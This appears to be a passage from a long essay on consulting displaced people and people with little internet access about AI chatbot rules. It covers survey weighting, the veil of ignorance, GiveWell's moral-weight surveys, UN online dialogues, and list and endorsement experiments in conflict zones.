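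In a follow-up, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that people could shift society's combined values by changing who belongs to it, even through genocide. Expulsion would have the same effect. If an army drives people out of a province and a developer then surveys its residents, the survey will favour those who stayed or moved in.

Measurement isn't neutral either. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much less people value future gains than present ones. The estimated discount rates ran from minus 6 percent to infinity, and much of the variation seemed to come from the methods. Suppose a man in a camp takes $50 today instead of $100 next month. An economist might infer that he cares little about the future, when he may only doubt that the agency will still be there to pay him. If the economist asked about his daughter's schooling, it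 might turn out to matter to him more than almost anything else. Hardship may also have changed what he wants, which is a further problem. Baum sees hardly any alternative to measurement by proxy when nobody can reach the person.

### What happens to 1.4 percent

The third choice, how to combine the answers, can leave displaced people without influence even if a survey includes them perfectly. They make up about 1.4 percent of humanity, so a proportional sample of 1,000 contains about 14 of them. The margin of error for a random group of n people is roughly

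1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who give a particular answer. For an evenly divided group of 14 it comes to about 26 points. If half of the 14 say yes, the true figure among displaced people could be anything from 24 to 76 percent.

More precise answers would hardly change the overall result. Suppose developers survey people on whether a chatbot should refuse to help a stranger use a photograph to find out where someone lives. Among displaced people, some of whom are hiding from the men who drove them out, 90 percent want the chatbot to refuse, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. Displaced people are 1.4 percent of the world's population, so overall support is 0.014 × 90 + 0.986 × 40, or 40.7 percent. If the survey had missed every displaced person, it would have found 40.0 percent.

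Leaving out displaced people could shift the result of a yes-or-no question by at most 1.4 percentage points, which is less than the ordinary margin of error in a survey of 1,000 people. A developer who only wants to know what the average person thinks therefore has almost no reason to look for them. The case for finding them has to rest on their stake in the decision or on their standing.

The table compares ways of giving them more weight in this example. Without a special rule, the chatbot refuses only if more than half of the weighted answers favour refusal.

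| Rule | Result | Does the chatbot refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 40.7% want refusal | No |
| Interview 400 displaced people, then weight them back to 1.4% | 40.7% want refusal | No |
| Count each displaced person's answer 18 times | 50.2% want refusal | Yes |
| Allow the help only if most displaced people also agree | 10% of them agree | Yes |
| Let each country set its own default | Varies | Depends on where the stranger is |

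Oversampling means interviewing a small group in greater proportion than its share of the population. Interviewing 400 displaced people instead of 14 reduces the margin of error for that group from 26 points to 5. The developer learns much more about what displaced people want, but they gain no influence, because weighting reduces their share of the results back to 1.4 percent.

Weighting by stake gives displaced people influence, but I chose the number 18 because it is just enough to change the result. A developer would have to decide how much worse it is to be found by a militia than to go without a convenient tool, and whoever sets that figure has more power than any respondent. Displaced people may also disagree among themselves, since a mother searching for her son might want the same help that a woman in hiding fears.

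Rubenstein (2024), in *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations*, suggests another way to shift the balance. She points out that the all-affected principle also denies influence to people whom a decision does not significantly affect. If most of the 1,000 respondents have no real stake in whether chatbots trace people, removing their answers would increase the displaced people's share without multiplying anybody's vote. Somebody would still have to decide which respondents have a stake.

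A protected threshold, such as a separate majority among displaced people, can be set without estimating how much more they have at stake. Baum mentions the precedent of US states, which each have two senators regardless of population. The threshold does require a large enough sample. If 60 percent of displaced people accepted a proposal, a random group of 14 would still fail to produce a majority about three times in ten, while a group of 400 almost never would.

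Vetoes are harder to limit, because stateless people and persecuted religious minorities could make equally good claims to one. If every such group can block changes, the company's original rules will stay in force. A veto works reasonably well for stopping a particular use, such as tracing people from photographs, but it works badly when a displaced family asks whether to go home, because the chatbot has to say something and a refusal may be the worst answer.

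Questions like that one suit defaults that vary by place. A chatbot could recommend official advice where the authorities are trustworthy and relatives' reports where the authorities are a party to the war. But refugees are a minority in almost every country, about 3 percent in Germany, so the host population would usually set the default. And a default based on the user's location would not protect the woman in hiding if the stranger with the photograph is in another country.

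### Can developers decide fairly without asking?

One way to look for fair rules without consulting anybody is to use the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which means choosing principles without knowing what position in society one will occupy. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, thinks that people behind the veil would choose different principles for different kinds of AI, and might insist that advanced AI bring the greatest benefit to the least well off.

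In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested the veil of ignorance in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants who did not know their own position more often chose principles for AI that put the worst-off first, and more often endorsed such principles on reflection. The researchers attribute the difference to greater concern for fairness, not to political views or attitudes to risk.

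The experiments suggest that the veil makes people more willing to protect a small group, but they don't suggest that reason requires it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) recounts that the economist John Harsanyi thought people behind the veil would try to raise average wellbeing instead. The disagreement matters for displaced people. Suppose they are 1.4% of the population, and a feature makes each of them 50 units worse off and everyone else 1 unit better off. The average rises by 0.986 × 1 − 0.014 × 50, or about 0.3 units, so Harsanyi's chooser would accept the feature, while Rawls's would reject it.

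Both choosers also need to know that the loss is 50 rather than 5, which is hard to guess from a comfortable office. The veil of ignorance can give developers a reason to put displaced people first, but developers would still have to ask displaced people what would help.

Human rights are a more concrete substitute. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that many of the principles in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, draw on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The advantage of rights as a minimum standard is that they apply however many people support them. If tracing someone from a photograph endangers her life, the chatbot should refuse, even if only 40.7 percent of people want it to. A developer could adopt this rule now without a survey, and Stilz and Carens would presumably approve.

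Rights give less guidance when they conflict. The mother looking for her son can appeal to the protection of the family, while the woman in hiding can appeal to privacy and security. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises a right to seek asylum, but does not settle how frankly a chatbot should describe a smuggler's route to someone who may drown taking it. Company staff will have to interpret the Declaration, and will do so better if they have heard from people who made the journey.

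The most ambitious substitute is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. A superintelligent AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and "had grown up farther together", and act on that instead of their present wishes. Yudkowsky meant this to be fair, writing that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He also thought a strong preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak one held by 60 percent, which would favour small groups with a lot at stake.

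Baum objects that somebody still has to make all three choices, deciding whose wishes to extrapolate, whether people reflect alone or together, and how to combine the results. More reflection doesn't guarantee better values either. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, concluded through reasoning that it is wrong to have children. There is also no working procedure, and an attempt today would have to start from existing data about displaced people, which for many of them is mostly what others have written. Even a flawless procedure, much like the machine that predicts everybody's answers, could give a developer all the information it needed and still leave displaced people with no control over the result.

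### One standard or many?

Peter and Devlin argue that consultation cannot produce a model aligned with everyone. Any alignment favours some group, and a few companies now choose that group for the whole world. They want communities to align models for particular uses, with room for disagreement inside the community and real power for those who take part. Open-weight models, which other people can download and retrain, already make this partly possible. If a refugee organisation ran its own model for refugees, displaced people would make up nearly everyone it served instead of 1.4 percent. If the organisation answered to them, they could also dismiss anyone who ran it badly.

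Such an organisation would need money and engineers, and its model would not affect the one that the landlord in Poltava uses, whereas a single global standard would. The standard would also give a woman who flees from Sudan to Chad the same protection in both countries, and an AI company could cite it when a government demanded a local version that helps to track down people who have left. Critics would have one document to contest instead of hundreds. But whoever drafted that document would have power over everybody. Steingrüber and Baum also raise the worry that what everyone can agree on may be too little to guide a model.

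These two proposals suit different kinds of rule. Communities can safely differ over how a chatbot talks to its own users about religion, family or official advice, because the people who receive the answers are mostly the people who chose the rules. Differences are unsafe when the rules govern whether a chatbot helps a user trace, profile or turn away somebody else, who may live in another country and have no account. A common floor is most defensible for these rules, and people who never use a chatbot have their strongest claim to a say in them.

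## How can people with little or no internet access be asked directly?

People with little or no internet access may well have views on how AI should behave, such as whether it should help a stranger find them. Survey researchers have for decades asked such people about vaccines, harvests and elections in person, by phone or over the radio. Asking them about AI is harder because they may never have seen it.

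### Visits, calls and radio

Face-to-face interviews can reach the widest range of people. Researchers usually choose villages and urban districts at random, list the households in each, then pick some households and one adult from each. A local interviewer reads out the questions and writes down the answers, so the respondent doesn't need a phone or any schooling. These surveys are expensive. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)* gives a budget of $474,374 for a survey that reached about 1,820 poor people in Kenya and Ghana, or about $261 per respondent. Fieldwork accounted for $104,214 of that, or about $57 per respondent. Household lists also leave out displaced families who sleep in a school or a relative's yard.

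In a phone survey, a computer generates random phone numbers and interviewers call them from a safe city, so they don't have to travel. A man with two SIM cards is twice as likely to be called, so his answers should get half the weight. If a woman shares a phone with three other adults and the interviewer picks one of the four at random, she has a quarter of the usual chance of being interviewed, so her answers should get four times the weight. That weight is correct only if the phone's owner lets her take the call.

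In a recorded call, the listener hears questions in the local language and presses 1 for yes or 2 for no. Extra calls cost little more than the airtime, but people readily hang up on a recording, and nobody notices when a listener has misunderstood. People can answer text messages when it suits them, but texts work only for short questions and for people who can read.

On interactive radio, a presenter discusses a question and listeners reply by call or text, sometimes using a missed call that costs them nothing. The broadcast may reach a whole camp, including people without phones. But the people who reply have selected themselves, so the station cannot calculate a margin of error. Radio is better for explaining a subject before a survey than for counting opinions.

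| Method | What the respondent needs | Main cost | Who tends to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | A place where an enumerator can find them | Staff and travel | People near fighting, in hiding or on the move |
| Call from an interviewer | A phone and a signal | Interviewers' time | People without their own phone, more often women |
| Recorded call | A phone and a signal | Airtime | The same people, and those who hang up |
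| Text message | A phone and the ability to read | Message fees | People with little schooling |
| Interactive radio | A radio, and a phone to reply | Broadcast time | Anyone who doesn't feel moved to reply |

Combining two survey methods can give a more accurate result than using one method with a larger sample. Suppose 60 percent of adults in a district have a phone, a call costs $10 and a visit costs $60. With $12,000, researchers could call 1,200 phone owners and get a margin of error of about 3 points. But if the answers of people without phones differed by 20 points, the result for the whole district would be 8 points off. For the same money, the researchers could call 600 people and visit 100 who have no phone. The margin of error would grow to nearly 5 points, but this would remove the error caused by leaving out people without phones.

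### Finding people who are on no list

Displaced people in a city often live scattered among other residents, and some are hiding, so knocking on random doors would find very few of them. Respondent-driven sampling, which the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced in 1997, finds them through people they know. Researchers interview a few displaced people, pay them, and give each of them perhaps three numbered coupons to pass on to acquaintances who are also displaced. Anyone who brings in a coupon gets an interview, a payment and coupons of their own, and their recruiter gets a small bonus.

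People with many acquaintances are more likely to receive a coupon. To correct for this, researchers ask each respondent how many displaced people in the city they know, and divide that person's weight by the answer. If d is that number, the estimated share of people who hold an opinion is

sum of 1/d over respondents who hold it ÷ sum of 1/d over all respondents

Suppose the coupons bring in 60 market traders, who each know 30 other displaced people, and 40 live-in domestic workers, who each know 10. The traders' combined weight is 60/30, or 2, and the domestic workers' is 40/10, or 4. The domestic workers therefore make up an estimated two-thirds of the displaced population, though they were 40 percent of the sample. If 80 percent of the traders and 20 percent of the domestic workers want a chatbot to help trace missing relatives, support is 56 percent before weighting and 40 percent after.

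The correction is only as accurate as people's estimates of how many others they know. If the domestic workers say 15 instead of 10, the weighted result rises to 46 percent. The chains must also be long enough that the choice of the first few people no longer affects the result. People mostly recruit others like themselves, so 100 respondents may give researchers no more information than 40 people chosen at random. If two communities have fled from each other, the coupons may never pass from one to the other.

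The method also creates a record of who knows whom. For a woman in hiding, that record could be more dangerous than anything she said in the interview, even if it contains no names.

### Asking villagers to weigh lives against income

The closest precedent for putting hard moral questions to poor, mostly rural people comes from charity evaluation. GiveWell, a non-profit that recommends charities, uses moral weights to compare programmes that prevent deaths with programmes that give people money. Each weight expresses the value of an outcome as a multiple of the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) explains that GiveWell used to ask its own staff for weights and take the median. In August 2019, preventing the death of a child under five had a weight of 48, and preventing the death of someone older had a weight of 85.

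GiveWell then paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey people like those the charities serve. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey, which ran from May to September 2019. The team chose two poor areas in each country, then randomly selected smaller districts and communities within them, 80 percent of them rural. Community leaders ranked households by wealth, interviewers checked the ranking with a short poverty questionnaire, and the team chose at random whether to interview a man or a woman. Of the people approached, 94 percent agreed to take part and finished the survey. The 1,820 people in the analysis lived on roughly $2 a day, adjusted for local prices. Only 44 percent could read and write, and in Ghana only 19 percent could.

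In one part of the survey, enumerators asked people what they would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. They described a new disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would save 5 or 10 of those 20. They showed the risk in pictures, with red for people still in danger and green for those the medicine protected. In pilots, a printed card with a list of prices had failed with people who could not read, so enumerators used it only as an aid and accepted any amount. Respondents had very little cash, so they could spread the payments over ten years.

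Before this, the enumerators taught people about risk, using examples such as lotteries, dangerous roads and the chances of dying, and counted how many explanations each person needed. After the training, 58 percent answered all four basic questions correctly at the first attempt. On a harder question, whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the greater risk of death, only 34 percent were right the first time, although GiveWell reports that 92 percent were right after at most two explanations. The main results leave out the 37 percent of respondents who failed at least one of four tests of understanding.

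The remaining people would pay $393 on average, adjusted for local prices, to cut their risk by 5 in 1,000. Economists divide the payment by the risk reduction to get the value of a statistical life, here 393/0.005, or about $79,000. This is more than double the estimate from one standard method of extrapolating from rich countries. But the value depends on the size of the risk reduction people are asked about. Those who heard about the 5 in 1,000 reduction first offered $452 for it, while those who first heard about a reduction twice as large offered $668, only about 50% more. These offers imply values of about $90,000 and $67,000.

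The other part avoided small probabilities by asking people to choose between programmes for their community. In one choice, programme A saves six children and gives $1,000 each to five families, while programme B saves five children and gives $1,000 each to ten families. If someone kept choosing A, the enumerator raised the number of families in B, up to 10,000. People handled this format much better. 95 percent chose the better programme when one was plainly superior, and 92 percent gave the same answer when the enumerator repeated a choice later.

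However, 38 percent always chose saving the extra child over cash, even when the cash was $10 million. The share was 52 percent in Ghana and 24 percent in Kenya. Many said that no sum could justify passing up a chance to save a life. These respondents have no exchange rate that a statistical model could estimate, and their answers made the average very imprecise. The central estimate was 91 cash transfers per child's life, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 178.

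When respondents made similar choices between people of different ages, they placed the highest value on children under five. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* reports that they often mentioned a child's potential. The model also gave people over 40 a negative value, which would mean that saving them made the community worse off. It is hard to believe that many respondents meant this, and GiveWell took it as a possible sign that the method is unreliable.

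### What GiveWell did with the answers

IDinsight converted the answers into moral weights by dividing the dollar values by $286, its estimate of the cost of doubling a very poor person's consumption for a year. The table shows the results beside GiveWell's weights.

| Source of the weights | Preventing the death of a child under five | Preventing an older person's death |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 48 | 85 |
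| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choices for the community | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |

GiveWell moved partway towards the respondents' view of the value of life relative to income. On age, it dropped its staff's preference for older people but did not adopt the respondents' preference for small children. These changes had no major effect on the funding it recommended in 2019. IDinsight's later article *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* credits the survey with moving money towards health charities, which may be true of later years.

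The survey could not provide weights for narrower age groups, so in 2020 GiveWell asked about 70 of its largest donors. Their answers shaped the present scale, on which saving a newborn counts as 84, a five-year-old 134 and a forty-year-old 86 (GiveWell, 2025). GiveWell admits that these donors know little about the lives they were asked to value and calls its whole approach unsatisfactory. So the villagers influenced a funder that directed $397 million in 2024, but they had no power over how it used their answers.

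In 2025 GiveWell paid for new pilots in Kenya and India, partly to find out whether better questioning would change the minds of people who never chose cash. According to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, the team asked respondents to explain the task back, gave them time to think and tried rewards for honest answers. None of this made the answers more consistent than before. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still refused any amount of cash, almost exactly the same share as in 2019. Confusion is therefore a less likely explanation, but it is still unclear whether people were stating a firm moral view or rejecting the question.

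A survey about AI should therefore let people answer "never" and report how many do. If a third of respondents think a chatbot must never reveal where a person is hiding, averaging their answers with everyone else's would obscure that.

### Putting a question about chatbots to someone who has never used one

If a developer wants to know whether a chatbot should withhold distressing news, asking a farmer with little internet access directly would probably get a polite guess. The interviewer needs a story that involves the same choice and as few unfamiliar things as possible.

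In a first draft, a displaced woman might ask a machine whether the road to her village is open, on the morning after an attack there. Most respondents would surely want the machine to mention the attack, because she might walk into it. Their answers would be about her safety and would say little about distress. A pilot with a dozen people should reveal the mistake, and the next version could go like this:

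> Amina fled her village three months ago. Her mother stayed behind. Amina can ring a number for advice, and a machine answers in her language. It is not a person. Today she asks what time the clinic opens. The machine has the answer. It has also received a report that armed men attacked her village last night and that people died. Out of ten reports like this, seven turn out to be true. Should the machine tell her about the attack, ask whether she wants to hear bad news, or only answer her question?

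The enumerator then asks why, because answers like "she would want to pray for her mother" and "she might hear it from someone cruel" support different rules. The phrase "seven out of ten" is used because people in Kenya and Ghana coped better with numbers of people than with small risks.

The same survey can include the checks. Respondents retell the story in their own words. They also choose between two machines that are identical except that one gives the wrong clinic hours, and anyone who picks the one with the wrong hours has probably misunderstood. Later, the enumerator repeats the main question. Half the respondents, chosen at random, could hear a version of the story in which a neighbour answers the phone instead of a machine. With 200 people in each half, a gap of more than about 10 percentage points between the two halves' answers would suggest that respondents hold machines and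 people to different standards.

Translation needs its own pilot. Redfern and colleagues dropped the word "vaccine" in Ghana because the two local languages did not distinguish it clearly enough from "medicine". If a language has one everyday word for both keeping quiet and deceiving, the machine in the story will seem to be lying.

Each change that makes the question answerable also removes something from it.

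| In the developer's question | In the story | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot | A machine that answers the phone | It may store what Amina says, and a company can change it overnight |
| Withhold | Three possible replies | Softer wording, or waiting until she has someone with her |
| Distressing news | An attack on her mother's village | Illness, a failed asylum claim, a missing child |
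| Should | What is best for Amina today | One rule for millions of people, including those who use the machine to deceive |

More stories can restore some of this. Suppose 80 percent want Amina to hear about the attack, but only 30 percent want the machine to tell an old man that his cancer will kill him. The developer would learn that no single rule about distressing news fits what people want. But somebody still has to decide what separates the two cases. If company staff do it alone, they could turn the farmer's sensible answer about Amina into a rule the farmer would reject. The easiest safeguard is to read her the draft rule, along with a new story that shows what it would do.

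### A citizens' assembly with members who had no connection

Unlike a survey, a citizens' assembly gives randomly chosen people time to learn about a subject and debate it before they give their views. In 2021, the Global Assembly tried this with 100 people from around the world, who discussed the climate and ecological crisis. Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes the aim as building citizens' power independently of institutions.

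Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* describes how the organisers drew 100 points on the globe by lottery, using a NASA map of population density so that densely populated places were more likely to be chosen. Near each point they looked for a trusted local organisation, such as a community centre or library, to act as host. The hosts recruited candidates, translated the materials, and helped members get online and follow the discussion. The organisers chose members from the candidates so that the group matched the world's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education.

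Democracy International's *Global Assembly* reports that 60 assembly members came from Asia and 17 from Africa, and that 70 lived on $10 a day or less. This is a far poorer group than any online panel could supply. All members were paid. They met for 68 hours over 11 weeks, according to *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, and wrote a declaration for the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow.

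The hosts made this possible, but they can also introduce bias. A librarian who has to find candidates will think of people she knows and trusts. If the lottery picks a besieged town, the nearest working organisation may be on the other side of the front line. A member who needs an interpreter depends on the host's choice of words.

An assembly of 100 people is too small to guarantee seats for small groups. Even if displaced people were as likely to be chosen as anyone else, about one such assembly in four would have no displaced members. The organisers hoped to draw 1,000 points in future, which would make it almost certain that some members were displaced.

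A local assembly can meet without the internet, which a global assembly needs to connect its members. Global Assembly also let anyone, anywhere, hold a community assembly using the same learning materials. People in a refugee camp could hold one to debate the rules for a chatbot, then send out their conclusions on paper. Participants would be self-selected, so the result would show how one group reasoned but could not represent a population.

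### The UN's online dialogues in Yemen and Libya

Peace mediators, like AI developers, have the problem that they usually talk to the powerful. Since 2020 the UN has used Remesh, an online platform on which one moderator can question up to 1,000 people at once. Participants write answers and then vote on a sample of other people's answers. An algorithm predicts how they would have voted on the rest, so the moderator can quickly see which answers have broad support. CMI (2026), a Finnish peace organisation, says the UN has adapted the platform for more than 20 settings.

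The first use in an active UN mediation was in Yemen in June 2020, when more than 500 Yemenis took part over two days. OSESGY's *UN Special Envoy’s office for Yemen concludes first online mass consultations* (2020) reports that 99 percent of them considered paying civil servants' salaries both important and urgent. Only 57 percent lived in Yemen, mainly in three cities, and at most 35 percent were women. Most worked with civil society organisations, because the envoy's office had found participants through such groups. People without internet access were absent, as were most villagers, although they make up the majority of Yemenis. The envoy acknowledged that his reach was limited.

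Some people who logged in still could not take part fully. In OSESGY's *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*, a journalist in Sana'a describes repeatedly refreshing the page on a slow connection. Muna Luqman, who founded an aid organisation, left most of the open questions unanswered because the platform moved on before she could finish, although she types quickly. People with the worst connections probably had the most trouble taking part. Luqman and the journalist still valued the anonymity, which the journalist thought let Yemenis talk freely.

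In October 2020, the UN mission in Libya (UNSMIL) held a two-hour dialogue with about 1,000 people aged 18 to 30. It reported their views but not how many were women, displaced or poor. UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021), on a dialogue in January 2021, also reports participants' views without these numbers. Another dialogue, in late October 2020, was open to all Libyans, but people had to register on a website, according to Libya Herald's *UNSMIL launches Libyan Political Dialogue Forum interactive platform* (2020), so only those who were online could take part.

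These dialogues did reach people with power. In January 2021, 76 percent of participants wanted national elections that December, and twelve days later the acting envoy, Stephanie Williams, reported this to the Security Council. ICIP's *Peace in the digital age* attributes to Williams the view that the dialogues helped press politicians to acknowledge popular opinion. The elections did not take place that December. But if such a figure can influence the Security Council, it matters that nobody outside the mission could tell whether the thousand participants were representative of Libya's population.

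### An automated interviewer on WhatsApp

A later consultation in Yemen dealt with the problem of speed. *AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen* (Kufus, 2026) describes how CMI questioned 150 young people between January and March 2025 about a plan for the country's future that the main parties had drafted. A WhatsApp chatbot asked each of them ten open questions in Yemeni Arabic, waiting for each answer before sending the next question. People could write a reply offline and send it when the connection returned.

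About 60 percent of the answers were voice messages, which were longer than typed answers and contained more examples. The average answer ran to 250 words, and 94 percent of participants completed all ten questions. Speech-recognition software transcribed the voice messages, and another AI tool grouped the arguments and linked each one to the participant's words so that staff could check it. The tool made some mistakes that matter in Yemeni politics, such as confusing federalism with decentralisation, and staff had to correct them. While 77 percent liked the plan, they split almost evenly on whether democracy or stability should come first.

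Like Anthropic's interviews with Ukrainians, the consultation shows that an automated interviewer can get full answers from people in a war zone. It is weaker evidence about people who are offline, because all the participants had WhatsApp and party officials had nominated them from among their parties' politically active young members. Kufus does write that voice messages got around literacy barriers and helped to include rural areas. The chatbot also asked set questions and could not follow up on a vague reply. An AI interviewer that called ordinary phones could reach people who have no smartphone or cannot read, but it would still have to understand a farmer's dialect on a bad line, which CMI did not test.

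Kufus attributes the participants' trust mostly to CMI's long presence in Yemen and the parties' endorsement. Kufus also warns that people are often reluctant to tell an anonymous chatbot their political views. CMI collected no names and WhatsApp encrypts its messages, but a checkpoint guard who takes someone's phone can play any voice messages still on it.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

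If a consultation brings together groups of different sizes, the largest can drown out the rest. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, dealt with this in dialogues they ran from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. They adapted a method they had first developed for an OpenAI-funded programme on democratic input to AI, so it could be used again for questions about chatbots.

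The participants were peace activists in three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group first met separately on Remesh to state its values and red lines. The results gave the groups some reason to trust each other. For instance, Palestinians named calls for forced displacement as a red line, and Israeli Jews had independently said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. About 120 people then joined a dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English.

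To find common ground, the team ranked each statement mainly by its support in the group that favoured it least. Suppose 80 people from one side and 20 from another vote on two statements.

| | Support among the 80 | Support among the 20 | Overall support | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 95% | 40% | 84% | 40% |
| Statement B | 75% | 70% | 74% | 70% |

A simple count favours A, but this method favours B because it gives a small group as much power as a large one. A language model then condensed the leading statements into a few clear ones while keeping the participants' own phrases. Reviewers from each side checked the wording, and everyone voted on the final text without any AI predictions.

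All ten final statements the team published had at least 84 percent support in every group. The top demand to world leaders, an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, had at least 92 percent. The lowest figure, 84 percent, was for a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements. This agreement was striking for those months, but the participants already worked for peace, and Konya and colleagues say they did not represent the two populations. They also warn that bland statements tend to rank higher, since people agree more easily on human dignity than on a border.

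No representative online panel exists for the West Bank and Gaza, so Konya and colleagues suggest that a varied group of people with internet access draft the statements online. Interviewers would then hold the final vote with a representative sample, by phone and in person, including in refugee camps. A developer could use the same method to write rules for a chatbot, for the cost of an ordinary survey. People in the camps could reject a draft rule, but they could not add one that nobody online had thought of unless some of them also helped with the drafting.

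## Can answers given in war, hunger or dependence be taken as people's values?

When people in a refugee camp vote on a draft rule for a chatbot, the result shows what they were willing to say in that camp, to that interviewer. Some may have hidden their real view out of fear, and others may have given the answer they thought the interviewer wanted. Others may have answered honestly, but want less than they otherwise would because they have learned to expect little. These problems need different solutions, because a technique that protects frightened people does not help those who have stopped wanting what they can't have.

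### Hiding an answer in a total

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people in a town held by a militia think a chatbot should tell users about the militia's crimes. Few would say yes to a stranger at the door. A list experiment lets them answer indirectly. A random half of the respondents hear three harmless statements, such as that a chatbot should help children with homework. The other half hear the same three plus the one about the militia. The interviewer asks everyone how many statements they agree with, but not which ones.

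If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.1, the extra statement accounts for the difference:

2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3

The extra statement raises a person's total by one only if they agree with it, so about 30 percent of people want the chatbot to report the crimes, but the interviewer cannot tell which ones.

This works only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they answer the other three. It also exposes people whose answers fall at either end of the scale. Anyone who answers "four", for example, reveals that they agree with every statement. Researchers therefore try to include one harmless statement that nearly everyone accepts and another that nearly everyone rejects.

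List experiments are also imprecise, because most of the variation in the totals comes from the harmless statements. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) analysed 30 years of list experiments in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*. According to *Familiar Faces, Honest Answers?* (Baseler, Chen and Ginn, 2026), that analysis implies that a list experiment needs about 14 times as many respondents as a direct question to be equally precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the 30 percent would be about 11 points instead of 3, so a direct question will usually come closer to the truth unless fear shifts the answers by more than about 5 points. Blair, Coppock and Moor found that direct answers to sensitive questions were typically less than 10 points off.

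People in a town under a militia may well give answers that don't reflect their real views. Bertelli, Calvo and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes and behaviors in a fragile state. A list experiment in Mali*, compared list and direct questions among 1,500 people across the country. They found significant bias in answers about the military regime and foreign armed forces.

### What men in Afghan villages would say

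An endorsement experiment avoids asking about the sensitive subject. Lyall, Imai and Blair (2011), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, used one in January and February 2011 to find out whom Afghan villagers supported in the war between the Taliban and ISAF, the NATO-led foreign force. They randomly chose five of the 13 mostly Pashtun provinces, then districts, villages and households, and surveyed 2,754 men in 204 villages. The Afghan survey firm negotiated access with elders, militia commanders and Taliban leaders. On average, three other people were present at each interview, so a direct question about the Taliban could have endangered everyone there.

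The interviewers instead asked what each man thought of a plan to reform the prisons. Some heard only that it was a recent proposal, some that it came from the Taliban, and some that it came from foreign forces. Both sides had called for such reforms. If men liked the plan less when told it came from foreign forces, it was probably because they disliked those forces. The team combined the answers on four such plans. The result shows which side men leaned towards, but unlike a list experiment, it doesn't give the percentage of supporters. A man might also rate a plan lower because he doubts its sponsor would carry it out.

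Men whom ISAF had harmed supported ISAF less and the Taliban more, but men whom the Taliban had harmed supported the Taliban only slightly less and did not support ISAF more. Lyall and colleagues attribute this difference to people's tendency to excuse their own side.

The interviewers asked about the harm itself directly, and at most 2 percent of men declined to answer or said they didn't know. In pilots, men had been eager to give details. People in a war may therefore talk openly about what happened to them while hiding whom they support. But open answers can still be inaccurate. Slightly more men reported harm from ISAF (37 percent) than from the Taliban (33 percent), whereas according to ISAF's own records the Taliban caused 89 percent of incidents that killed or wounded civilians. Lyall and colleagues point out that the men were also counting damage to property and may have blamed ISAF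 for attracting roadside bombs. Some may also have been careful about what they said about the Taliban in front of others.

The survey left out women and large towns. In one district of Helmand where ISAF was still fighting the Taliban, many men refused to answer even the indirect questions.

*Comparing and Combining List and Endorsement Experiments* (Blair, Imai and Lyall, 2014) compares the endorsement results with those of a list experiment on the same men. Interviewers named the Karzai government, a village development programme and local farmers, and asked each man how many of them he supported. One group of 918 heard only these names, another also heard "foreign forces", and a third also heard "the Taliban". The two methods gave similar results for foreign forces, but the list experiment failed to measure support for the Taliban.

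| Number supported | Men who heard the basic list | Men who also heard "the Taliban" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 188 | 0 |
| 1 | 265 | 433 |
| 2 | 265 | 287 |
| 3 | 200 | 198 |
| 4 | Not possible | 0 |

A man in the second group who answered "none" would have shown the onlookers that he did not support the Taliban, and one who answered "four" would have shown that he did. Nobody in that group gave either answer. The average was 1.52 in the first group and 1.74 in the second, which would normally mean that 22 percent supported the Taliban. But the second group probably included about 188 men who supported nobody, roughly as many as the first. If they all said "one" to be safe, that alone would raise the group's average by 0.20, so fear could explain nearly all of the apparent support.

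### Answering the person who brings the aid

People who are not afraid may still adjust their answers to suit someone they depend on. Most surveys of Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh use Bangladeshi interviewers, whom refugees may associate with the aid agencies. For *The role of interviewer ethnicity on survey responses* (2022), Miles, Els and Ramizova had Bangladeshi interviewers question 639 refugees in five camps and Rohingya interviewers question another 717, at randomly chosen locations, in early 2021.

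| | Told to Rohingya interviewers | Told to Bangladeshi interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of food, health, shelter and education services | 63 to 87% say bad or very bad | Most say good or very good |
| Saw a Bangladeshi aid worker being rude to someone | 32% | 2% |
| Saw a Bangladeshi aid worker threaten someone | 17% | 0% |

The answers differed significantly on 34 of the 40 questions. Refugees were more willing to tell Rohingya interviewers that they had sold food aid, which they might well hide from anyone who could cut their rations. Their answers about whether they could borrow food from neighbours, which has little to do with aid agencies, did not differ significantly.

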